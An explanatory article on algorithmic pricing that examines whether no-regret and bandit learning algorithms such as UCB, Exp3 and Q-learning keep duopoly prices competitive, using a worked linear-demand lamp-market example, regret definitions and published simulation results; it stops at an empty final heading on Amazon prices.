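# Do no-regret and bandit pricing algorithms keep prices competitive?

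## Price competition, the competitive benchmark and learning sellers

Algorithmic pricing uses software to set and change the prices of goods. It is common in online retail, where a shop may have far more products than its staff could price by hand. Some programs follow fixed rules, such as matching the cheapest rival. Others learn by trying different prices, recording the profit from each, and moving towards the most profitable ones. For many of these learning programs, computer scientists have proved that the seller will have little "regret", which means roughly that it could not have earned much more with a simple alternative, such as keeping one price throughout. These proofs are about the seller's profit, and it is a separate question whether prices also stay low for buyers when several sellers learn at the same time.

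Suppose two online shops sell similar desk lamps, and each uses a program that resets its lamp's price every fifteen minutes. Each program has data on its own shop's profit but not on the other shop's price, and the owners have never spoken. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, opens with a similar story about two booksellers, but their programs also use the rival's past prices. The booksellers' profits dip at first, then prices and profits rise together, and both managers happily keep the software. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated a case close to that of the lamp shops and found that long-run prices ranged from about the competitive level to about the monopoly level, depending on how noisy the profit figures were.

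The assumption that sellers ignore their rivals has some empirical support. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2016 study of best-selling Amazon products by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, which estimated that only 2.4% of sellers used pricing algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, report that the same study found algorithmic pricing on about a third of roughly 1,600 best-selling products in 2015, and that by 2021 more than 130 companies offered a total of 185 pricing algorithms. The Amazon data are over ten years old, so they are a weak guide to how today's software works.

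### One period of price competition

The competitive benchmark comes from a single period without learning. Sellers set their prices simultaneously, buyers respond, and each seller earns its price minus its unit cost on every unit it sells. A seller's best reply is the price that earns it the most given its rivals' prices. In a Nash equilibrium, every seller's price is a best reply to the others, so no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The price in this equilibrium is the competitive price, while the monopoly price is the one that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Any lasting price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, however it came about.

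"Competitive" does not mean "equal to cost". A seller whose product differs a little from its rival's can profitably charge more than cost without any coordination, as Harrington also points out. How much more depends on how buyers respond to prices, and three models of demand recur in this literature:

- In the all-or-nothing model, which economists also call Bertrand demand, the cheapest seller gets every buyer, and sellers who tie for cheapest share them. With equal costs, each seller wants to undercut the other until the price reaches cost and nobody earns anything.
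- In the linear model, a seller's sales fall in a straight line as its own price rises and grow in a straight line as its rival's price rises. A seller who is slightly dearer loses some customers and keeps the rest.
- In the logit model, each buyer picks one of the products or buys nothing, and a product's share of buyers falls smoothly as its price rises. Here too the competitive price normally lies above cost.

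The choice of model matters because some theorems about learning sellers hold under one kind of demand and fail under another.

### A worked example

Hansen and colleagues used a linear market with two identical sellers and zero cost. If a seller charges $p$ and its rival charges $q$, the seller's sales are $0.48 - 0.9p + 0.6q$, so its profit is

$$\pi(p,q) = p\,(0.48 - 0.9p + 0.6q).$$

To find the best reply, hold $q$ fixed and set the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero. This gives $0.48 - 1.8p + 0.6q = 0$, or

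$$p = \frac{0.48 + 0.6q}{1.8}.$$

At the competitive price both sellers are on this line and charge the same amount. Setting $p = q$ gives $1.2p = 0.48$, so the competitive price is 0.40. Each seller then sells 0.36 units and earns 0.144.

If both sellers charge the same price $p$, each earns $p\,(0.48 - 0.3p)$, which is highest at the monopoly price, $p = 0.80$. Each then has sales of 0.24 and a profit of 0.192. Compared with competition, the price is twice as high, sales are a third lower and profit is a third higher.

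Each seller has a reason to leave 0.80, though. The best reply to a rival at 0.80 is 0.533, which raises the seller's profit from 0.192 to 0.256 and cuts the rival's to 0.064. The rival's best reply to 0.533 is 0.444, the best reply to that is 0.415, and the sequence converges to 0.40. Sellers who keep making the best reply to each other's latest price approach 0.40 from any starting point, which is much of the reason for expecting that price. But working out a best reply requires knowing the demand curve and the rival's price, and the lamp sellers know neither.

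A still smaller version of the market is useful for following a learning program by hand. Suppose each seller can charge only 0.40 or 0.80. The seller's own profit is then:

| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 0.40** | 0.144 | 0.24 |
| **Seller charges 0.80** | 0 | 0.192 |

A seller earns more by charging 0.40 than 0.80, whatever its rival charges. Yet both sellers earn more when both charge 0.80 than when both charge 0.40. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to charge 0.40. Limiting sellers to these two prices slightly understates the temptation to undercut, because it rules out the most profitable cut, to 0.533.

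### How a seller learns a price

A seller who does not know its demand curve has to learn it by trying prices, which can lose profit. A lamp seller who tests 0.80 while its rival charges 0.40 sells nothing for fifteen minutes. But a seller who tests too little may settle on a bad price because a good one did poorly in a few early trials. Testing prices is called exploration, and using the best price found so far is called exploitation. Multi-armed bandit algorithms, named after the slot machine, balance the two, treating each price as one arm. The simple ε-greedy algorithm charges a random price in a small fraction ε of periods and the best price so far in the rest. UCB, the algorithm in the simulations by Hansen and colleagues, adds a bonus to each price's average profit, larger for prices it has seldom tried, and picks the price with the highest total.

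These programs work with bandit feedback, which means that after each period the seller learns only the profit from the price it charged. With full feedback, the seller also learns what every other price would have earned in that period. Suppose a seller charges 0.40 while its rival charges 0.80. Under bandit feedback, it learns only that it earned 0.24. Under full feedback, it also learns that 0.80 would have earned 0.192 and 0.533 would have earned 0.256. Full feedback is the classical assumption in the theory of online learning (Hartline 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). A shop could come close to it with a good demand model and knowledge of its rival's price. Bichler and colleagues think bandit feedback is the more natural assumption for large retail platforms, where sellers face many substitutes and have little or no information about demand or other sellers' strategies.

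With a single seller and stable demand, a bandit learner is mostly just slower than one with full feedback, because it can reach the same answer by trying each price often enough. With a second learning seller, the profit from each price depends on what the rival charges. Charging 0.40 earns 0.144 when the rival charges 0.40 and 0.24 when the rival charges 0.80. A bandit seller's average for 0.40 mixes these two profits in the proportion they occurred. If the rival's price tended to be higher when the seller tried one price than when it tried the other, the comparison between the two is skewed. Full feedback avoids this problem because it compares both prices against the same rival price. In the two-price market, a seller with full feedback and exact profit figures would see 0.40 earn more than 0.80 in every period.

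### High prices and collusion

Economists mostly use the word "collusion" more narrowly than many people, who would say that the two lamp sellers' programs had colluded if they ended up at 0.80. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies with a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing. High prices alone are not enough, since a government price floor above the competitive level would produce them without any collusion by the sellers.

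The simplest such scheme is to charge the high price as long as everyone has done so, and to switch permanently to the competitive price once anyone has charged less. Suppose that both sellers in the linear example follow it, and that each values next period's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of today's. Staying at 0.80 forever is worth $0.192/(1-\delta)$. Undercutting brings 0.256 once and 0.144 in every later period, which is worth $0.256 + 0.144\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. Staying is at least as good whenever $\delta$ is 4/7 or more. So a moderately patient seller keeps its price at 0.80 because it would lose more later from a cut than it would gain now. Harrington takes collusion to be this link between a firm's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow, and the high price to be the result of collusion.

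One reason to insist on the link is that a price of 0.80 is likely to last longer if the prospect of punishment sustains it, because the seller then has no better price to move to. A seller who charges 0.80 by mistake gives up 0.064 per period and may eventually notice or buy better software.

Harrington's distinction matters less to buyers. Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, whom Bichler and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that harm to consumers "comes from supracompetitive prices", whatever policy or learning algorithm produced them. Bichler and colleagues agree, and count any lasting supracompetitive outcome of learning algorithms as "algorithmic collusion", provided that nobody designed the algorithms to produce it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, likewise suggest that the term may need widening, after finding near-monopoly prices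 between strategies that contain no explicit threat. Price is the right measure of whether the market is competitive for buyers, but Harrington's distinction is still needed to understand why a high price lasts and how to bring it down. It is clearer to keep "collusion" for the scheme and "supracompetitive" for the price.

### The Q-learning result and the dispute over it

The best-known evidence that software can learn to collude in the narrow sense comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning sellers compete in a logit market with fifteen possible prices, where each could base its price on both sellers' prices in the previous period. Average profits ended up 70 to 90 percent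 of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which in the linear example would mean between 0.178 and 0.187 per seller. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both returned to roughly their earlier prices over the next several periods. Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

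den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that reading. They cut the market down to two prices, which leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check every one. Besides always charging the low price, they found two equilibria with something like a reward and a punishment in them. Neither exists at the start, when the programs pick nearly every price at random. In the setting they simulated, one appears once the chance of a random pick has fallen below about 52 percent, and the other once it has fallen below about 29 percent. In 1,000 simulated runs, about 43 percent ended in one of these two. Some 53 percent ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria at all, though prices there could still be high. den Boer and colleagues also showed that strategies without any collusive scheme can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced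 price cut.

The 53 percent figure is for the two-price market and can't be applied directly to one with fifteen prices. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, both sellers were playing best replies to each other in about half the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 percent, so large mistakes are unlikely to explain the high prices. These results don't show how many sessions relied on punishment, because two strategies can be best replies to each other without involving punishment.

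The objection about time seems harder to answer. At the midpoint of the parameters that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about 24 years if each period lasts fifteen minutes. They acknowledged the problem but noted that prices begin to rise much earlier and that sellers might train programs before using them. In the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

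Other evidence is mixed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, as reported by den Boer and colleagues, found that prices became competitive once the algorithms also took account of what other prices would have earned, which is close to moving from bandit to full feedback. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared self-learning algorithms with human sellers in the same market. Prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people in two-firm markets. In three-firm markets, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

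The Q-learning result, though disputed, made simpler learning programs look safe. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, the extra profit shrank to little more than the coarse grid of prices would produce by itself. That fits the theory, since a program with no record of its rival's behaviour cannot punish it. Standard bandit and no-regret algorithms keep no such record either, and their optimality proofs seem to rule out the other route to high prices, a failure to optimize. But Waltman and Kaymak had already found in 2008 that Q-learning sellers without memory, competing in quantities rather than prices, held back output even more than sellers with memory did. Calvano and colleagues suspected that those sellers had failed to learn. That explanation is harder to apply to the sellers simulated by Hansen and colleagues, which used UCB, an algorithm with an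 optimality proof. With little noise, they still finished at prices near 0.80, where each earned 0.192 but could have earned 0.256. The proof assumes that each price's profits are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which isn't true when the rival is also learning.

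## What a no-regret guarantee promises when rivals also learn

Some pricing algorithms have proofs that do not assume independent draws. In all of these proofs, regret is the profit from some alternative way of pricing minus the profit the seller actually earned. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows. The proofs' definitions of regret differ in which alternatives they include and in what they assume the rival would have done under each one.

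A no-regret guarantee can only compare an algorithm with fairly simple alternatives, because no algorithm can be guaranteed to come close to the best price in every period. Blum and Mansour prove this in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* by constructing an environment that always favours the action the algorithm is least likely to choose.

In the formulas below, $p_t$ is the seller's price in period $t$, $q_t$ is its rival's price, and $T$ is the number of periods.

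### Stochastic regret

Suppose that the profit from each price $p$ is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes. Let $\mu(p)$ be the mean of that distribution and $\mu^*$ the highest mean of any price. Stochastic regret is

$$R_{\text{sto}}(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(p_t)\right].$$

This comparison holds each price's profit distribution fixed. It applies when a rival tosses a coin every period to choose between 0.40 and 0.80. In the two-price lamp market, 0.40 earns 0.192 on average against this rival and 0.80 earns 0.096, so every period at 0.80 adds 0.096 to the seller's stochastic regret. UCB is the standard algorithm for this setting. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show that its stochastic regret grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$. That logarithm doubles when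 $T$ rises from a thousand periods to a million.

If the rival is learning too, there is no fixed $\mu(0.40)$, and the formula has nothing definite to measure.

### External regret

External regret needs no assumption about where the rival's prices come from. It takes the prices the rival actually charged and compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price against them:

$$R_{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p,q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t,q_t).$$

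With full feedback, a standard way to keep external regret low is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights. The seller adds up what each price would have earned so far and picks a price at random, giving higher probabilities to prices with higher totals. If $U_p$ is the total for price $p$ and $h$ is the highest possible profit in a period, the probability of charging $p$ is proportional to $(1+\epsilon)^{U_p/h}$. The seller learns slowly when $\epsilon$ is small, but is also hard to mislead.

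Exp3 adapts this method to bandit feedback. The seller divides the profit it sees by the probability with which it chose that price, and records zero for every other price. If it charges 0.80 with probability one tenth, it multiplies each profit from 0.80 by ten, which makes up on average for the nine periods in ten when it charged a different price. Exp3 also occasionally picks a price uniformly at random, to keep these probabilities from becoming too small.

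Hartline bounds the expected regret per period for $k$ prices by $2h\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ for exponential weights and $2.63\,h\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ for Exp3. In the two-price lamp market, $h$ is 0.24, and a seller who always charges 0.80 against a rival at 0.80 gives up 0.048 per period. The bound falls below 0.048 after about 70 periods, or 18 hours, for exponential weights and after about 240 periods, or two and a half days, for Exp3. A lamp seller running either algorithm, tuned for that length of time, therefore could not be expected to keep charging 0.80 alongside its rival for much longer than that.

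Both algorithms choose at random, which they must do to guarantee low external regret. Hartline shows that any deterministic algorithm can do badly in the worst case, because an opponent who can predict its next action can make that action the worst one. UCB is deterministic once its past profits are known, so it can't have a general guarantee of low external regret. The two-price lamp market is easier than the worst case because 0.40 earns more than 0.80 whatever the rival charges, but a seller who knew that wouldn't need a learning algorithm.

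### Swap regret

Swap regret allows a larger set of alternatives. It compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by following a rule $f$ that replaces each price, whenever it was charged, by some other price:

$$R_{\text{swap}}(T) = \max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(f(p_t),q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t,q_t).$$

This comparison also holds the rival's actual prices fixed. *From External to Internal Regret*, by Blum and Mansour, gives the example of an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time she bought IBM. Charging one price throughout is the special case where $f$ replaces every price with the same one, so swap regret is never lower than external regret.

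A seller can have zero external regret while its swap regret keeps growing. Suppose one buyer arrives each period, will pay up to 3, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. The sellers have no costs, can charge 1, 2 or 3, and are equally likely to make the sale if they tie. If both charge 3 in odd periods and 1 in even periods, each earns 1.5 and 0.5 on average, or 1 per period overall. Charging 2 throughout would also have averaged 1, with 2 in odd periods and nothing in even ones. Always charging 1 or 3 would have earned less, so external regret is zero. But charging 2 instead of 3 in odd periods, and still 1 in even periods, would have earned 2 and 0.5, an average of 1.25. Swap regret therefore grows by 0.25 per period.

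In this example, the seller's own price gives information about its rival's price, because the rival charges 3 whenever the seller does. A seller with low external regret doesn't have to use that information, but one with low swap regret does. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) call swap regret "calibrated regret" in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*.

Blum and Mansour also show how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The seller runs one copy of the algorithm for each price. The copy for 0.80 has the job of working out what the seller should have charged in the periods when it charged 0.80. Each period then goes as follows:

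1. Every copy recommends a probability for each price. Say the copy for 0.40 recommends 0.40 with probability 0.9, and the copy for 0.80 recommends 0.40 with probability 0.6.
2. The seller looks for probabilities that stay the same if it first picks a copy with them and then follows that copy's recommendation. Here they are 6/7 for 0.40 and 1/7 for 0.80, since $0.9 \times 6/7 + 0.6 \times 1/7 = 6/7$.
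3. The seller draws its price with these probabilities.
4. It passes on the profits that each price would have earned, scaled by 6/7 for the copy for 0.40 and by 1/7 for the copy for 0.80.

Because of the second step, the copies' scaled profits add up to the seller's expected profit, and the seller's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. With $N$ prices, the seller needs roughly $N$ times as many periods to bring swap regret per period down to a given level as it would for external regret. Blum and Mansour's version for bandit feedback is slower still. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) later gave a conversion that does not require a finite list of prices.

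### Two sellers at 0.80

If both lamp sellers in the full linear market charge 0.80 in every period, each earns 0.064 less per period than it would by charging its best reply, 0.533. Its external regret is therefore $0.064\,T$, which grows without limit. After a year of fifteen-minute periods, it is about 2,243, a third of what the seller has earned. Swap regret is the same, because a seller who has used only one price has only one price to replace.

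A seller in the same market can estimate that it has zero regret if it treats each price's profits as random draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose it tried 0.533 a few times early on, when its rival happened to be trying 0.533 too, and earned 0.171 each time. Its records show a profit of 0.192 at 0.80, so 0.80 looks like the best price and its estimated regret is zero. But the records don't show what 0.533 would earn against a rival who stays at 0.80.

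### Policy regret and the threat of a price war

So far the rival has had no plan for responding to a price cut. If it instead follows the reward-punishment scheme described earlier, charging 0.40 forever after any price below 0.80, it is no longer clear that the seller should regret staying at 0.80. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret compares the player's results with those from an impossible situation, in which the player takes different actions but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. For the lamp sellers, this would be a price cut that the rival never notices.

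They propose policy regret instead. Let $q_t^{p}$ be the price that the rival would have charged in period $t$ if the seller had charged $p$ from the start. Then

$$R_{\text{pol}}(T) = \max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p,q_t^{p}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t,q_t).$$

This comparison holds the rival's strategy fixed and lets its prices change. If the rival threatens a permanent price war, a seller that always charges 0.533 would earn 0.256 in the first period and 0.128 in each later one. A seller that always charges 0.40 would earn 0.24 in the first period and 0.144 in each later one. Staying at 0.80 earns 0.192 every period. Over three or more periods, no other fixed price would earn more in total, so a seller that stays at 0.80 has zero policy regret. Its external regret still grows by 0.064 per period, because external regret compares its earnings with what it would earn by undercutting a rival that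 stays at 0.80.

If both sellers follow this strategy, they are colluding in Harrington's sense, and neither has any policy regret. A guarantee of no policy regret, which counts rivals' reactions, therefore permits collusion. Policy regret better measures whether the seller is serving its own interests, but external regret is more useful to buyers because it leaves out the threat that keeps the price up. External regret also fits the competitive benchmark better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that equilibrium is defined in much the same way, since a player in equilibrium has no reason to change its behaviour if its opponent does not react.

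No choice of prices lets the seller keep both external regret and policy regret low. If it cuts to 0.40 in the first period and stays there, its external regret remains close to zero, but its policy regret grows by 0.048 per period, because it earns 0.144 when it could have earned 0.192. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that against some opponents, every sequence of actions with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. The price-war rival is one of these opponents.

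Whether an algorithm can achieve low policy regret depends on the rival's memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee it against a rival with unlimited memory. For example, the rival might respond to any price cut with a permanent price war, and a seller that learns this by cutting its price has already started the war. If the rival remembers only a limited number of periods, an ordinary algorithm such as Exp3 can achieve low policy regret with a simple change. The seller keeps each price for a block of periods longer than the rival's memory, then gives the algorithm the block's average profit as if it came from one period.

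This change could leave buyers worse off. Suppose the rival remembers one period, and charges 0.80 if the seller's last price was at least 0.80 and 0.40 otherwise. If the seller holds one price over a long block, it earns about 0.192 per period at 0.80, about 0.144 at 0.40 and about 0.128 at 0.533. The seller's algorithm would learn to charge 0.80, and doing so would satisfy its guarantee of low policy regret.

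The conflict disappears if both sellers use algorithms like exponential weights or Exp3. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call such algorithms stable, meaning that changing a few recent observations barely changes what they do next. A stable rival hardly reacts to a brief price cut, so a seller with low external regret also has low policy regret if policy regret counts the rival's reactions over only a fixed number of recent periods.

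### The argument that no-regret sellers must compete

Low external or swap regret thus rules out two sellers sitting at 0.80 forever. It is tempting to conclude that sellers with no-regret algorithms are immune to high prices altogether. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Every seller runs an algorithm with a no-regret guarantee.
2. The guarantee's assumptions hold when rivals learn too.
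3. Joint play without regret is an equilibrium, of some kind, of the one-period game.
4. Every equilibrium of that kind has competitive prices.

Together they imply that prices will be competitive. Premise 3 is a theorem for external and swap regret, but the equilibria in it are broader than the Nash equilibrium behind the competitive price. They are joint distributions of prices, in which the sellers' prices may move together. A joint distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no seller gains by committing to one fixed price $p'$:

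$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(p,q)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\pi(p',q)] \quad \text{for every } p'.$$

It is a correlated equilibrium if no seller gains by replacing any of its prices with another:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(p,q)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\pi(f(p),q)] \quad \text{for every rule } f.$$

The same conditions must hold for the rival. The usual picture is a mediator who draws a pair of prices and privately tells each seller its own. In a correlated equilibrium, each seller is content to charge the price it hears. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each seller only has to prefer following the mediator to choosing one price in advance and ignoring the advice. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

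Real lamp sellers have no mediator, but a random draw from their price history can replace one. Picking one of the $T$ periods at random and reading off the two prices gives a joint distribution. The most a seller could gain on average by committing to one price against this distribution is its external regret divided by $T$. If no seller has any external regret, the distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. Likewise, if no seller has any swap regret, it is a correlated equilibrium. These results hold approximately when regret is small. Blum and Mansour show that if no seller's swap regret exceeds $R$ after $T$ periods, none could gain more than $R/T$ per period by using a fixed rule to replace each of its prices with another.

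The theorem applies to the whole log and does not imply that prices settle down. The sellers who alternate between 3 and 1 have no external regret, so their log is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but they could alternate forever. The theorem also implies little about the latest price. If both lamp sellers charge 0.80 in 1,000 periods out of a million and 0.40 in the rest, each one's external regret is at most 64, or 0.000064 per period, even if those 1,000 periods are the most recent ten days.

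Policy regret does not fit premise 3. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that when two players have low policy regret, their play approaches a "policy equilibrium", which includes how each player responds to the other's past actions. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria lead to play that is not a coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-period game.

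The other premises also need testing, starting with Premise 1, which is a factual claim about every seller's software. Hartline, Long and Zhang stress that a seller can keep its own swap regret low whatever its rivals do, but the joint distribution is an equilibrium only if every seller does so. Some common algorithms fail the premise without doing buyers much harm. For example, an ε-greedy seller that never reduces ε keeps charging random prices, so its regret per period never reaches zero, even if it charges 0.40 nearly all the time. The price-war seller also fails the premise, but with more harm to buyers.

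Premise 2 fails for UCB's guarantee, which covers only independent draws. External-regret guarantees allow for any sequence of rival prices, but whether they hold against a rival who reacts can depend on the details of the algorithm. Hartline gives the example of perturbed follow-the-leader, which adds a random bonus to each price's past profits and picks the price with the highest total. Drawing the bonuses once at the start is enough if the rival's prices are fixed in advance, but the seller should draw new ones every period if the rival reacts.

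Whether Premise 4 holds depends on how buyers respond to prices and on which kind of regret the sellers avoid. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that when demand is all-or-nothing and two sellers have equal costs, coarse correlated equilibria can keep prices high but correlated equilibria cannot.

If two sellers face a game with a high-priced coarse correlated equilibrium, some pair of no-regret algorithms will reach it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) therefore argues that one such equilibrium is enough to show that sellers can collude while having no external regret. But the algorithms that reach it may be contrived. For example, a programmer could give both sellers the same schedule of prices and have each switch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the other departs from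 it. Maiti and colleagues warn that their result does not show what any particular no-regret algorithm will do, which depends on how it explores and updates its prices. Even where premise 4 is false, sellers using Exp3 may end up at the competitive price, but proving that they do would require details of how Exp3 works beyond its regret guarantee.

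## Why UCB sellers can settle on high prices, and what stops them

Premise 2 fails for UCB because UCB's guarantee assumes independent draws. Two lamp sellers using UCB can break this assumption within a few periods, although neither would see anything odd in its own data. They can then end up charging 0.80 in a market where a seller earns more at 0.40 whatever its rival charges.

### The first twenty periods

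In every period, UCB computes an index for each price $p$ and charges the price with the highest one:

$$I_p(t)=\bar{\pi}_p+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_p}}.$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_p$ is the average profit from $p$ so far, and $n_p$ is the number of times the seller has charged it. The second term, the bonus, falls each time the seller charges $p$ and rises slowly while the seller charges other prices, so the seller occasionally retries even a price with a poor record. An untried price has an infinite index, so the seller tries every price once before repeating any. The seller breaks ties at random.

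Suppose that profits contain no noise and that both lamp sellers happen to start at 0.80. In the second period, both try 0.40. Each has now recorded a profit of 0.192 from 0.80 and 0.144 from 0.40, and the next four periods go as follows:

| Period | Index of 0.40 | Index of 0.80 | Both charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.626 | 1.674 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.809 | 1.369 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 1.461 | 0.80 |
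| 6 | 1.483 | 1.285 | 0.40 |

The sellers choose the same price because they have the same records and follow the same deterministic rule. They then earn the same profit, so their records still match in the next period, and they keep choosing the same price forever. So neither learns what it would earn by charging 0.40 while its rival charges 0.80.

At first the bonus dominates and the sellers simply alternate. In periods 19 and 20 they charge 0.80 twice running for the first time, because the gap between the two averages has started to outweigh the difference between the two bonuses. From then on, they stay at 0.80 as long as

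$$0.192-0.144>\sqrt{2\ln t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{0.40}}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{0.80}}}\right).$$

While both sellers charge 0.80, the right-hand side slowly grows until they both try 0.40 again in the same period. That trial shrinks the bonus for 0.40, and they return to 0.80. Hansen and colleagues prove that the number of periods at the low price grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $t$, so its share of all periods falls toward zero. Their theorem covers any market of this kind with two sellers, two prices and no noise.

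The fall is slow in the lamp market. The sellers charge 0.40 in about 36 percent of the first 1,000 periods, 11 percent of the first year and 1 percent of the first million periods (28 years). Much of the delay arises because the bonus is scaled for profits between 0 and 1, while lamp profits never exceed 0.24. If the sellers measured profit as a fraction of 0.24, they would charge 0.40 in only about 1 percent of the first year.

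The sellers might instead start at different prices. They then swap prices in the second period, so each has earned 0.24 from 0.40 and nothing from 0.80, which makes 0.40 look much better. Their records now match, so they charge the same price from the third period on. Each later trial earns 0.192 at 0.80 and 0.144 at 0.40, and as these trials accumulate, the misleading first results affect the averages less. With these particular profits, the two averages tie at 0.16 after six trials of each price. If the sellers break the tie differently, they swap prices in the next period and their records match again, so the tie only delays the rise to 0.80.

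### What the guarantee is worth here

When the sellers start at the same price, a seller always earns exactly 0.144 from charging 0.40 and 0.192 from charging 0.80. Nothing in one seller's data suggests that the profit from each price isn't fixed, because no seller ever charges 0.40 alone, which would earn it 0.24.

Each seller's regret is low by its own records. After a year it has charged 0.40 about 3,800 times and given up 0.048 each time, a total of 184, which grows only logarithmically, as UCB guarantees. Its external regret comes from the roughly 31,200 periods when it charged 0.80. In each of them, it could have earned 0.048 more by charging 0.40 against the price its rival actually charged. That comes to about 1,500, nearly a quarter of the profit it earned, and it grows by almost 0.048 per period. The theorem that connects external regret to coarse correlated equilibrium therefore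 does not apply to these sellers.

In the full linear market, a seller's sales would fall by 0.3 units for each unit it adds to its price if its rival always matched the change, but by 0.9 if it raised its price alone. Sellers who estimate demand curves without their rivals' prices can also mistake the smaller drop for the effect of raising their price alone.

### Simulations with noise

Hansen and colleagues then simulated the full linear market, with 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of a cent. They used UCB-tuned, a refined version of UCB that adapts the bonus to how much each price's profits vary. Because the sellers try the 91 prices in random order, their first trials no longer mirror each other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and any common movement in their prices has to develop as they learn.

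They also added a random error to each profit figure, drawn evenly from between $-1/\delta$ and $1/\delta$, and called $\delta$ the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1/10 the error can be as large as 10, which swamps a profit of 0.144. At a ratio of 10 it is at most 0.1, still twice the gap of 0.048 between the profits from joint competition and joint monopoly. Each run lasted 2 million periods, and the prices below come from the last 1,000 periods of 500 runs at each ratio:

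| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs with prices within a cent | Share of best-reply profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1/5 | 0.45 | 4% | 96% |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

The last column, another form of external regret, compares each seller's profit with the most it could have earned against the prices its rival charged. With the least noise, sellers still earned 19 percent less than this maximum after 2 million periods.

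Noise protects buyers by making the sellers compete, but it also makes learning harder. When a single UCB program set both products' prices to maximize their joint profit, it reached a median of only 0.66 at the noisiest setting, short of 0.80. That difficulty may also partly explain the low duopoly price at that setting. But the single program found prices of 0.76 or more once the ratio reached 1/2.5, where two rivals still charged about 0.48. Poor learning therefore can't be the main reason for the competitive prices.

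Two further experiments test whether the sellers' prices moving together causes the high prices. In the first, both sellers used ε-greedy and charged a random price in 1 percent of periods. Their random trials were independent, and the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. In the second, one seller used UCB and the other instantly copied its price. Prices then matched what a monopolist running UCB would charge, even with the most noise. Hansen and colleagues found the same dependence on noise with logit demand and with another deterministic bandit rule, the Gittins index.

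They leave open how much noise is enough, but the lamp market allows a rough estimate. Suppose one potential buyer arrives every fifteen minutes. If both sellers charge 0.80, each sells a lamp with probability 0.24, and its profit has a standard deviation of 0.34. At 0.40, the probability is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.19. The simulated errors have these standard deviations at ratios of about 1.7 and 3, in the range where the median price was around 0.70. With ten potential buyers per period, profits vary less relative to their average, and the comparable ratios are about 5 to 10. With one potential buyer a day, they are about 0.15 to 0.25, where the median price was below 0.50. These figures are approximate because real sales noise has a different shape from the simulated errors, but they suggest that the risk of high prices is greatest for products that sell in volume and small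 for the slow-selling products that make up much of an online shop's catalogue.

### Prices on Amazon

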